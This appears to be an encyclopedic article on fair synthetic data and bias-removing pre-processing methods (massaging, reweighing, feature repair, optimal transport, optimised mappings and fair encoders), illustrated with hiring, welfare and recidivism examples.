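# Fair synthetic data: representations and generative models designed to remove bias, from FairGAN onward

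## What counts as a fair dataset

Fair synthetic data is artificial data about people that a computer model generates from real records, meant to keep decisions based on it from disadvantaging a group such as women or an ethnic minority. The real records usually come from earlier human decisions, such as who got a loan, who got a job or whom the police arrested. Machine-learning models find patterns in such records and apply them to new people, so if the earlier decisions were discriminatory, the model tends to discriminate too. Since about 2009, researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the data before a model learns from it. Some methods edit the existing records, and others convert each record into a coded version that hides the person's group. *FairGAN* (Xu and Zhang, 2018) went further and generated entirely new records.

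Researchers divide each record into three parts. The protected attribute, S, is the characteristic that should not drive the outcome, such as sex or race. The outcome, Y, is a yes-or-no result, such as a hiring decision. The features, X, are everything else in the record. A classifier is a model that predicts Y from X, and sometimes from S too.

### How a model repeats old decisions

In the 1970s a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote a program to screen applicants. He studied how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. From 1982 it did all of the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth as proxies. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview,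 whatever their academic record, and as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview as a result. The program was "merely reflecting that already in the system", according to *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 medical journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It reproduced the panel's prejudice through the same close agreement that would normally count as a sign of a good model.

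Modern systems do the same fitting automatically. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers made the tool neutral to those terms, but people who knew the project said it might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

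Deleting S from the data achieves what researchers call fairness through unawareness, which requires only that a classifier not have S among its inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the idea ineffective because a model can usually predict S from other features, known as proxies. Removing the proxies that people can name may still leave S predictable, since several features that each predict S weakly can together predict it well.

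Smart Check, a model used by Amsterdam's welfare office, was meant to pick out benefit applications that deserved investigation. The city left gender, nationality and age out of its 15 features and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Yet the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant if they had a non-Western nationality.

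### One hiring file, several histories

Suppose a firm has records of 100 men and 100 women who applied for a job. It hired 50 of the men and 20 of the women. The parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' positive rates, is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The ratio of these rates is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, well below the 0.8 minimum set by the "80% rule" in the legal literature.

Neither number reveals how the gap arose. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, separate two mechanisms. In labelling bias, suitable members of the disadvantaged group enter the data as unsuitable. In under-representation bias, their records go missing. Either one can produce the firm's file, and so can a real difference between the applicants:

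| What happened | Women who applied | Suitable women | What the file shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers rejected 30 suitable women | 100 | 50 | 20 hired out of 100 |
| Records of 60 suitable women never reached the file | 160 | 80 | 20 hired out of 100 |
| Fewer suitable women applied | 100 | 20 | 20 hired out of 100 |

A model trained on the data from the first case can treat women worse than the managers did. Suppose 50 of the 100 women have strong applications. Applications are an imperfect guide, so 33 of those 50 would do the job well, as would 17 of the other 50. The managers reject 60% of the suitable women at random, which leaves about 13 hires and 37 rejections among the 50 women with strong applications. A model that can tell women from men, and is trained only to minimise its errors on this data, makes the fewest errors by rejecting every woman while still accepting the men with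 strong applications. The gap between men's and women's acceptance rates grows from 0.30 in the data to 0.50 in the predictions.

The data may also contain too few people from a group. If the file held 100 men, 50 of them hired, and ten women, five of them hired, its parity gap would be zero, but a model would have only ten records from which to learn which women are suitable. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 45% of the images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it do worse on some categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures come from India or Pakistan.

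Collecting more data fixes this shortage but not distorted outcomes. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, show why with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles and fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same with a model for rating job candidates, without success, because human raters had scored the women in the new records just as they had scored those in the old ones.

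The data in the last row of the table are accurate but can still be biased. Suresh and Guttag use the term historical bias for data that correctly describe a world that a model ought not to perpetuate. Their example is an image search for "CEO" at a time when women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. People have to decide whether the results should match that figure, since no statistic computed from the data can settle the question.

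### Four definitions of fairness

Besides unawareness, three definitions recur throughout the literature. All of them concern a classifier's predictions, written Ŷ.

- Demographic parity requires that each group receives the positive prediction at the same rate: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = woman).
- Equal opportunity requires the same only among people who truly merit the positive outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = woman).
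- Equalised odds adds to equal opportunity a matching condition for people with Y = 0, so that both groups have the same rate of mistaken acceptances.

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are truly suitable. A classifier accepts 45 suitable and five unsuitable men, and 18 suitable and two unsuitable women. Its parity gap is again 0.30, and its equal opportunity gap is 45/50 − 18/50 = 0.54. It wrongly accepts 5/50 = 0.10 of unsuitable men and 2/50 = 0.04 of unsuitable women. It fails equalised odds because acceptance rates differ between men and women among both the suitable and the unsuitable.

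Hardt and colleagues have two objections to demographic parity. A firm could satisfy it by choosing 50 men carefully and 50 women at random, which does not help the women. And if the groups differ in their rates of the true outcome Y, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y. Equalised odds always permits a perfect predictor, which they count as a strength.

That strength depends on Y being trustworthy. If Y is the firm's own hiring record, a classifier that copies the managers exactly will pass equalised odds while hiring 50 men and 20 women. The best argument for demographic parity in data about past decisions is that it doesn't use Y. Blum and Stangl partly answer this argument. If the managers rejected suitable women at random, the 20 they hired are still a representative sample of suitable women, so a classifier's acceptance rate among them is a sound guide to its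 rate among all suitable women. Under that assumption, and with equally many suitable people in each group and not too much noise, they prove that learning under an equal opportunity constraint recovers the most accurate classifier for the undistorted population. Demographic parity does so only under narrower conditions. But prejudice is seldom random. If managers turned away mothers in particular, the women they hired would not be a representative sample, and the proof would not apply.

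The choice of definition can change which group appears to be treated worse. Amsterdam's first welfare fraud model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, reasoning that the harm comes from needless investigations.

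### Why repair the data

A developer can intervene at three points to reduce bias. Pre-processing corrects the training data, in-processing adds a fairness requirement to the classifier's training, and post-processing changes the classifier's predictions. Fair synthetic data is a form of pre-processing.

Fair datasets appeal to organisations that publish data, such as hospitals and statistics offices, because the publisher needs to remove bias only once. In-processing depends on every later user choosing a suitable algorithm and running it properly. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues requires S for each person at the moment of decision, and many lenders and employers do not hold it, though the publisher often does. The publisher may also already want to release synthetic records to protect confidentiality. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series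 Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, wanted synthetic intensive-care data that others could use for tasks nobody had specified when the generator was trained.

Unknown uses are also the plan's weak point, because the publisher has to choose one definition of fairness for all of them. Suresh and Guttag note that predictions independent of sex and race may make sense in hiring but not in medicine, where both can matter for understanding a patient's symptoms.

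### The models and the test data

Most methods for producing fair data use one or more of three kinds of neural network. One is the autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a record into a list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the record from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt records, so the list retains the record's main information. This list is called a representation, Z, and a classifier can use it in place of the original features.

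A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into a synthetic record. The discriminator receives real and synthetic records and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and adjusting the generator to make those estimates less accurate. In theory, training ends when the synthetic records follow the same distribution as the real ones.

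To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real records in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse a single step. To generate a record, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly.

All three are trained to reproduce the patterns in their data, so none of them removes bias unless someone changes the objective or the data.

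Two datasets appear in a large share of the experiments, despite known weaknesses. The Adult income dataset holds 48,842 records from the US census, with 14 attributes. Y is whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and S is usually sex. Men have the positive outcome more often, with a parity gap of 0.199. A simple classifier can easily predict sex from the other columns, partly because one of them distinguishes husbands from wives.

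The COMPAS recidivism dataset, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, covers more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A commercial tool called COMPAS had scored their risk of reoffending. Y is whether the police arrested the person again within two years, and S is usually race. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* that arrest is a doubtful measure of crime because the police watch minority communities more closely.

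### A fair dataset and a fair classifier

Xu and Zhang define fairness separately for datasets and classifiers. A dataset is fair if its recorded outcomes have no parity gap, and a classifier is fair if its predictions have none. A dataset can easily be made fair without making a classifier trained on it fair. For example, shuffling the sex column in the hiring file would spread the 70 hires so that about 35% of each labeled group was hired, nearly eliminating the parity gap. But each application would keep its old outcome, so a classifier trained on the applications would learn the same patterns as before and still reject women based on the same proxies for sex.

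Xu and Zhang ran a version of this on the Adult dataset, training a GAN to imitate the features and outcomes and then assigning sex at random. The parity gap in the synthetic data fell to 0.0025. A linear classifier trained on these records had a gap of 0.0018 when tested on more synthetic records, but 0.158 on real people. The same kind of classifier trained on the real data had a gap of 0.178, so training on the synthetic data barely reduced the gap for real people.

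In fair data, therefore, X must also not reveal the real S. The usual measure is the balanced error rate, which is computed by training a classifier to guess S from X and averaging its error rates on men and women. A rate of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than a coin toss. Xu and Zhang got 0.154 on the real Adult data.

The experiment also shows why the choice of test data matters. In 2017, Hyland and colleagues proposed the now-standard procedure, "train on synthetic, test on real". The researcher splits the real records in two and trains the generator on one part. The researcher then trains a classifier only on labelled synthetic records from the generator and scores it on the real records that the generator never saw. On images of handwritten digits, their classifier reached 97.5% accuracy this way, against 99.1% with real training data. The reverse test, training on real data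 and testing on synthetic, is easier to pass with a poor generator, because one that produces only a few kinds of record can still do well. *MedFlow* (2026), a generator of medical time series, still uses the 2017 procedure. For fair data, researchers measure both accuracy and the parity gap on the real test records.

The procedure can count correct predictions as mistakes, because the real test records contain the old outcomes. In the hiring example, a classifier that correctly accepted all 50 suitable women would appear to make 30 mistakes, one for each woman the managers had wrongly turned away. A drop in accuracy on such data may reflect a real loss or the intended correction.

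The people in held-out data may also differ from the next ones to apply. Amsterdam corrected its model by reweighting the training records, and in tests on real past applications the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But when the city tried the model on live applications, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports could not find a clear cause for the reversal, and the city ended the pilot in November 2023.

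## Methods that edit existing records

The oldest methods for producing fair data edit an organisation's existing records and need no generator. They change some of the outcomes, the features, or the weight each record carries in training.

### Rewriting outcomes

The most direct way to close a parity gap in a dataset is to change which people are labeled with the positive outcome. Kamiran and Calders (2012) call this massaging in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. The method relabels some rejected members of the disadvantaged group as accepted, and the same number of accepted members of the other group as rejected. The total number of positive outcomes stays the same, which suits a bank that can make a limited number of loans or a university with a fixed number of places.

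In the hiring file, where the firm hired 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, one such swap lowers the men's rate by 0.01 and raises the women's by 0.01. Closing the gap of 0.30 therefore takes 15 swaps, after which each group has 35 hires. In general, the number of swaps is

M = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (number of records),

or 0.30 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15 here. Kamiran and Calders prove that no other relabelling closes the gap with fewer changes while keeping the total fixed.

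To choose whom to relabel, the program first trains an ordinary classifier on the unedited data and uses it to score every record by how likely a positive outcome is. It then relabels the rejected women with the highest scores as hired and the hired men with the lowest scores as rejected. These people are the closest to the border between acceptance and rejection, so relabelling them should do the least harm to accuracy. But the classifier is trained on biased data, so if the managers undervalued graduates of a women's college, those graduates will score low and stay rejected.

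How the gap arose determines whether the new outcomes are closer to the truth. If the managers rejected 30 suitable women, massaging corrects at most 15 of those decisions, and it marks 15 suitable men as unsuitable. If the gap arose because fewer suitable women applied, all 30 changes are errors. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the recorded outcomes are biased. They still insist on it because any alternative would require an assumption about which people the original process had mislabelled.

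### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every outcome as it was and changes how much each record counts. A record with protected attribute s and outcome y gets the weight

W(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if S and Y were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. In the hiring file, half of the applicants are women and the firm hired 35% of all applicants, so under independence hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 of the records. They make up 20/200 = 0.10, so their weight is 0.175/0.10 = 1.75.

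| Records | Number | Share under independence | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 50 | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 35 |
| Hired women | 20 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 1.75 | 35 |
| Rejected men | 50 | 0.325 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 65 |
| Rejected women | 80 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.8125 | 65 |

In the weighted data, each group has 35 hires out of 100. During training, each mistake counts in proportion to the record's weight, so wrongly rejecting a hired woman counts 2.5 times as much as wrongly rejecting a hired man.

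The weights leave the features unchanged, including the proxies for sex, so the method can fail entirely. In the case where managers rejected suitable women at random, about 13 of the 50 women with strong applications were hired and 37 were rejected. With the weights, these count as about 23 hires and 30 rejections, so a model that can distinguish women from men still minimizes the weighted error by rejecting all 50. The 50 men with strong applications count as about 23 hires and 22 rejections, so the model still accepts them. The weights reduce the parity gap in the data to zero, but the gap in the predictions stays at 0.50.

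### Sampling, and what the edits achieved

For learning algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders build a new dataset whose four groups contain 35, 35, 65 and 65 records, as shown in the last column of the table. In uniform sampling, they draw records from each group at random, with repeats allowed.

Preferential sampling uses the same sizes but duplicates and deletes records near the border, again using scores from a preliminary classifier. In the hiring file, the program would duplicate the 15 hired women with the lowest scores and delete the 15 rejected women with the highest. It would also delete the 15 hired men with the lowest scores and duplicate the 15 rejected men with the highest. No outcome changes, but the program removes examples from which a classifier would learn to reject promising women.

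Kamiran and Calders tested all of these methods by editing only the training records and measuring the results on unedited ones. For comparison, they tried deleting the sensitive attribute S. On the Adult income dataset, deleting sex barely changed a decision tree's parity gap, which went from 0.165 to 0.167. On the 2001 Dutch census, it reduced the gap from 0.349 to 0.179, which was still large.

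Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. On the Adult data, preferential sampling reduced a decision tree's gap from 0.165 to 0.033, while the tree's accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. For a classifier that copies the majority outcome among the seven most similar training records, the gap fell from 0.179 to 0.001. Reweighing and uniform sampling did less well, but they too beat deleting S and the attributes most correlated with it in almost every case.

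The benefit of massaging depended on the learning algorithm. It reduced the parity gap more for unstable classifiers, whose predictions change a lot after small changes in the training data, than for stable ones. When Kamiran and Calders made a nearest-neighbour classifier more stable by increasing the number of neighbours, its accuracy and parity gap both rose. An organisation that publishes a massaged dataset can't promise a particular parity gap, because the gap depends on which classifier users train on the data.

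A zero gap may also be the wrong target. Kamiran and Calders consider it acceptable for a car insurer that looks at past accidents to refuse more men than women if more men have had several accidents. A single yes-or-no S can also hide differences within a group. A dataset might favour white women and disadvantage black women, but a correction based on sex alone would treat the two groups alike.

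### The 80% rule and guessing S

Editing the outcomes leaves the proxies in place. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, edit the features instead, and they take their standard of fairness from American law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court made a company stop using intelligence tests and high-school diplomas to select employees, because both were largely correlated with race. The ruling established the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a selection process can be unlawful because of its unequal results even if it never refers to race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency responsible for discrimination at work, recommends a simple test for it. A process fails the 80% rule if

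P(Ŷ = 1 | S = woman) / P(Ŷ = 1 | S = man) ≤ 0.8.

The hiring file fails this test, but that alone does not make the firm's conduct illegal, since an employer can argue that business needs justify the procedure.

Feldman and colleagues wanted to certify a dataset in advance, so that no classifier working from its features could fail the rule, whatever it was trained to predict. Their proof treats a hiring decision as a guess about sex. Suppose an observer guesses that everyone the firm hired is a man and everyone it rejected is a woman. The guess is wrong for rejected men and for hired women, so its balanced error rate is

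(0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35.

Now write β for the rate at which a classifier selects women. The classifier fails the 80% rule if it selects men at a rate of at least β/0.8 = 1.25β. It then rejects at most a share 1 − 1.25β of the men, and the observer's balanced error rate is at most

(1 − 1.25β + β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

So any classifier that breaks the rule also reveals S to this extent. For β = 0.20 the threshold is 0.475, and the hiring file's 0.35 is far below it. Conversely, if someone can guess sex from the features with a balanced error rate below the threshold, a firm that hired everyone guessed to be a man would break the rule. Here β is the share of women wrongly guessed to be men.

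An auditor certifies a dataset by training a classifier to guess S from X with the lowest possible balanced error rate. The dataset passes if that rate is above the threshold. Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine as the classifier, adapted to minimise the balanced error rate. They then trained three ordinary classifiers to predict the outcome. Except in a few cases very close to the threshold, predictions from the datasets that had passed the audit satisfied the 80% rule.

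The certificate is only as reliable as the auditor's classifier, since another classifier might find a pattern the first missed. It is also hard to obtain when the positive outcome is rare. If a firm selects 2% of women, the threshold is 0.4975, so sex must be almost impossible to predict from the features.

A later theorem removes the dependence on any one classifier. As del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) show in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, the lowest balanced error rate that any classifier can reach is

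1/2 × (1 − d),

where d is the total variation distance between the men's features and the women's. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of feature values. The applicants whom a classifier accepts are defined by such a set, so d is also the largest parity gap that a classifier using only the features can have. If d is 0.05, the lowest possible balanced error rate is 0.475. A classifier that accepts 20% of women can then accept at most 25% of men, which is exactly the limit of the 80% rule. The difficulty is practical: with many features and a limited number of records, d is hard to compute.

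### Repairing features

If a dataset fails the audit, Feldman and colleagues repair it. They change X and leave S and Y alone, working on one feature at a time:

1. Within each group, the program converts every value to a rank, meaning the share of the group at or below that value.
2. For each rank, it finds the value that each group has at that rank and takes the median of these values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
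3. It gives everyone at that rank the new value.

Their example uses invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After the repair, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A man two standard deviations above the men's average goes from 500 to 625, and a woman two standard deviations above the women's average goes from 750 to 625.

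The repaired score has the same distribution for men and women, so by itself it reveals nothing about sex. Of all the distributions the two groups could share, this one requires the smallest total change to the original scores. The repair keeps the order within each group, so an employer can still tell stronger female candidates from weaker ones.

The repair assumes that people with the same rank within their groups have equal merit. This may well be true if a biased test depressed men's scores in the example, in which case the repair corrects for the test's bias. But if the gap in scores reflects a real difference in something the job requires, the repair erases useful information.

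A full repair can cost a lot of accuracy, so Feldman and colleagues also offer a partial one, controlled by a number λ between 0 and 1. In the geometric version, each person's new value is

(1 − λ) × (original value) + λ × (fully repaired value).

With λ = 0.5, the man's value moves from 500 to 562.5 and the woman's from 750 to 687.5. A combinatorial version moves each person's value part of the way through the list of values that already occur in the data. This avoids creating new values but can reverse the order of two people in the same group. The two versions performed about equally well.

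Moving two distributions closer together does not necessarily make them harder to tell apart. If every man scored 400 and every woman 550, a half repair would give 437.5 and 512.5, and anyone could still tell a person's sex from the score. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose random repair, in which each record receives its fully repaired value with probability λ and otherwise keeps its original one. With λ = 0.5, half of the men and half of the women in this example would have the same score, and the lowest possible balanced error rate would rise from 0 to 0.25. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) likewise concludes that random repair, unlike geometric repair, tightly controls the total variation distance.

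### Results on three datasets

Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on the Adult data, on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people with age as S, and on the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters with race as S. They made 21 versions of each dataset, from untouched to fully repaired, and measured how well a classifier predicted the recorded outcomes. Their score was one minus the balanced error rate, so random guessing scores 50%.

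All three datasets failed the 80% rule before the repair, and a sufficient repair brought each above 0.8. A full repair lowered the score from about 74% to 72% on the Adult data, but from about 72% to 50% on the German data. A score of 50% means that the repaired features were useless for predicting who was a good credit risk. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the datasets explain the difference, since other fairness methods also lost accuracy on the German data.

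They also repaired the Adult data for sex and race together, ranking people within each combination, such as non-white women. The loss was close to the larger of the two losses from repairing for sex and race separately. They credited this partly to the size of the dataset, which left enough people in each combination.

The mild loss on the Adult data was measured only on features that can be ranked, mostly numbers such as age, years of education and weekly working hours. The repair relies on ranking, so Feldman and colleagues first deleted all features without an order, such as occupation and native country. These included the column that reveals sex by distinguishing husbands from wives.

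The firefighter data come from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a lawsuit over a city's decision to throw out the results of a promotion exam because too few minority candidates had passed. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city had acted on the basis of race. Feldman and colleagues call the situation circular and say that any repair for disparate impact has to address it. The ruling bears on their own repair, which uses a person's group to decide what score to record.

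### Repairing several features together

Repairing features one at a time can leave S predictable from their combinations. For example, men with high test scores might tend to have high interview scores, while women with high test scores tend to have low ones. Repairing each score separately gives it the same distribution in both groups, but high scores on both still suggest that the person is a man.

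Del Barrio and colleagues extend the repair to all features at once. There is no natural way to rank people on several features together, so they replace ranks with optimal transport. This moves one distribution onto another while keeping the total of a chosen measure, here the squared distance between each person's old and new features, as small as possible.

With 100 men and 100 women, the program pairs each man with one woman so that the sum of the squared distances within pairs is as small as possible. It then replaces both records in each pair with their midpoint. When the groups differ in size, the program may split a person's record among several partners, and it weights the average by group size. The resulting common distribution is called the Wasserstein barycentre. For a single feature, the pairing matches people of equal rank, so the method reduces to Feldman's repair.

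Once men and women have the same joint distribution of features, d is zero, and every classifier that uses only the repaired features satisfies demographic parity. This guarantee is much stronger than those of massaging and reweighing because it holds for any learning algorithm. It requires enough records to estimate both distributions, and new applicants' records must be repaired in the same way.

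### Limiting the change to each person

These repairs do not limit how much any one person's record can change. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) add such a limit and treat the task as a single optimisation problem. They look for a randomised mapping, a table that gives, for each kind of record (s, x, y), the probability of replacing its features and outcome with each possible pair (x′, y′). The mapping leaves S unchanged.

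The best mapping is the one that keeps the overall distribution of features and outcomes as close as possible to the original, while respecting two limits:

- **Discrimination.** For any two groups and for either outcome, the ratio of their rates in the new data must be within ε of 1: |P(Y′ = y | s₁) / P(Y′ = y | s₂) − 1| ≤ ε.
- **Distortion.** For each kind of record, the expected cost of the change must be at most c: E[δ((x, y), (X′, Y′)) | s, x, y] ≤ c. The user sets the cost δ of each possible change and can forbid some changes by making them extremely expensive.

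The data stay useful if their distribution stays close to the original, because a model trained on the new records should then resemble one trained on the old. For suitable measures of closeness, the optimization problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best possible mapping.

Without the distortion limit, the program could replace every person's features and outcome with those of someone drawn at random from the whole dataset. In the hiring file, about 35% of the men and 35% of the women would then be recorded as hired, which would satisfy the discrimination limit. The overall distribution would not change, so the measure of closeness would also be perfect. But each record would be unrelated to the person it was supposed to describe. If a bank used the same mapping on new customers, it would decide each application using a stranger's finances.

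### The COMPAS and Adult results

For the COMPAS data, the features were age band, severity of the charge and number of earlier offences. Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 1 for moving someone to the next age band or the next band of earlier offences, and 2 for changing the severity of the charge or changing "reoffended" to "did not reoffend". The penalty was 10,000 for moving someone more than one band or changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended".

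An earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), gives the rates before and after the transformation, with race and sex together as S, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5:

| Group | Recorded as reoffending, before | Recorded as reoffending, after |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

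The women's rates did not change, and the men's fell until they were within 10% of the lowest rate. The mapping could hardly ever turn a non-reoffender into a reoffender, so it could reach this result only by erasing recorded offences. Going by the figures, it did so for about a third of the black men recorded as reoffenders in the original data and about 6% of the white men. This may be a fair correction if the police arrested black men too readily, but otherwise the new data understate how often these men reoffended. The mapping also moved some men under 25 into the 25-to-45 age band, which had the side effect of raising the recorded reoffending rate among middle-aged white men with one to three earlier offences.

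The two limits can conflict. With the stricter distortion limit of c = 0.25, the solver found no mapping once ε fell to about 0.2. A user who wants more fairness than that has to accept larger changes to individual records.

In the published version, Calmon and colleagues trained two standard classifiers on the transformed data and measured their accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They set ε to 0.05 and 0.1, and compared the results with those from leaving the data unchanged, deleting S, and using an early fair encoder.

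On the COMPAS data, with race as S, deleting race barely reduced accuracy but left considerable discrimination. The encoder reduced discrimination further and kept accuracy high. The optimised mapping brought discrimination close to the chosen ε but lost more accuracy than the encoder. Calmon and colleagues attribute this loss to the restrictions they placed on the mapping, which has to stay within the distortion limit and keep the original features, whereas the encoder can use any representation.

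On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute S, deleting S reduced discrimination substantially. The optimised mapping reduced it further, again with some loss of accuracy, while the encoder had little effect at its recommended settings. Calmon and colleagues do not claim that their mapping is better than the encoder, because other settings would change the encoder's balance of fairness and accuracy.

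Calmon and colleagues' finding about deleting sex seems to contradict Kamiran and Calders, who found that deletion had no effect on the same dataset. The results probably differ because Calmon and colleagues used only two features, age in decades and education in years, which are weak proxies for sex compared with the marital and household columns they left out. An experiment with so few features is an easy test for any fairness method.

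They had little choice about this, because the method works only on discrete data and needs a probability for every possible change. The earlier COMPAS experiment had four groups, 18 combinations of features and two outcomes, which makes 144 kinds of record. Each could change into any of 36 combinations of features and outcome, so the method needed 5,184 probabilities. One more feature with ten values would multiply this number by 100. The method also needs enough people in every kind of record to estimate how common that kind is. Calmon and colleagues prove that the discrimination limit holds approximately for new people drawn from the same population, with an error that shrinks as the dataset grows and increases with the number of kinds of record. They suggest merging features first if there is too little data.

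### What happens to new applicants

The methods also differ in what an organisation must do when someone new applies.

| Method | What it edits in the training data | Edits a new person's features before the decision | Needs S at the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | Outcomes | No | No |
| Reweighing | Weights of records | No | No |
| Preferential sampling | Number of copies of records | No | No |
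| Feldman's repair | Features, one at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal-transport repair | Features, jointly | Yes | Yes |
| Calmon's optimised mapping | Features and outcomes | Yes, at random | Yes |

Kamiran and Calders deliberately avoided using the sensitive attribute, S, when making decisions. They thought it contradictory to use S in a decision that was not supposed to depend on it, and they warned that an organisation that did so might be held liable for reverse discrimination. Feldman's repair has to use S, because it changes a test score of 500 to a different number depending on whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

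Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2021), in *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning*, note that both the optimal-transport repair and Calmon's mapping require S. They hold that feeding S to a classifier is disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group, but that a separate step before the classifier may use it. The distinction is thin, because a repair that uses an applicant's sex and a classifier that uses the repaired score together form a rule that depends on sex. Calmon and colleagues also let the classifier use S, which they admit may count as disparate treatment. If the law forbids that, their guarantee requires an extra condition that makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may no longer find the best mapping.

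Their mapping is also random, so two applicants of the same sex with identical records can receive different features, and therefore different decisions. The distortion limit restricts how much the features can change, but even a small change can alter the decision for someone near the decision boundary.

Optimal-transport repair pairs only people who were in the dataset, so a new applicant has no partner. The organisation could add the applicant to the data and recompute every pair, but this is slow and would change everyone else's repaired records. De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, instead fit a smooth function through the existing pairs, which gives a repaired record for any new person. They tested it on simulated data and the German credit dataset. The function is valid only while new applicants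 come from the same population as the old ones.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport*, address the same problem for archives. They learn the repair from records labelled with S, use a statistical stopping rule to decide when they have enough records from each group, and then apply the repair to records outside that sample. The stopping rule is meant to protect small groups, whose distributions the method might otherwise estimate from too few people.

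AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit for reducing bias, includes reweighing, Feldman's repair and Calmon's mapping. For *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the toolkit's documentation and could not find which definition of fairness reweighing and Feldman's repair are meant to satisfy. They also could not find which types of dataset Calmon's mapping accepts, even though it can handle a continuous feature such as income only after someone has divided it into bands.

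## Encoders that hide the protected attribute

Feature repair keeps the original columns, so a repaired test score is still a test score. An encoder does not have to keep them. It converts each person's features X into a representation Z, which should keep what is useful about X and reveal nothing about S. If Z reveals nothing about S, any classifier that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity, as it would after a full optimal-transport repair.

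### Prototypes that both groups share

In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues have an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, encode the records. A vendor then trains any classifier it likes, but only on the encodings. This division of work comes from an earlier proposal by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. That proposal required someone to specify in advance how similar any two people were, and it could encode only people already in the dataset. Zemel and colleagues learn the encoding and part of the similarity measure from data, and their encoder also accepts new people. Calmon and colleagues later compared their optimised mapping with this method.

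The encoder compares each person with K prototypes, which are invented people described by the same features as the real ones. It turns the distances into probabilities:

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

where v_k is prototype k and d is a weighted squared distance. A person's representation is the list of these K probabilities. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y:

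- L_z adds up, over all prototypes, the difference between the women's average probability and the men's. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally.
- L_x is the squared difference between each record and its reconstruction, which is the average of the prototypes weighted by the person's probabilities.
- L_y is the error in predicting Y. Each prototype has a score between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the weighted average of these scores.

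A single optimiser adjusts the prototypes, their scores and the feature weights in the distance function together. The weights can differ between groups, because the same feature may mean different things in each. Zemel and colleagues give the example of two communities where different things predict success at university, high grades in economics in one and excellence in sport in the other.

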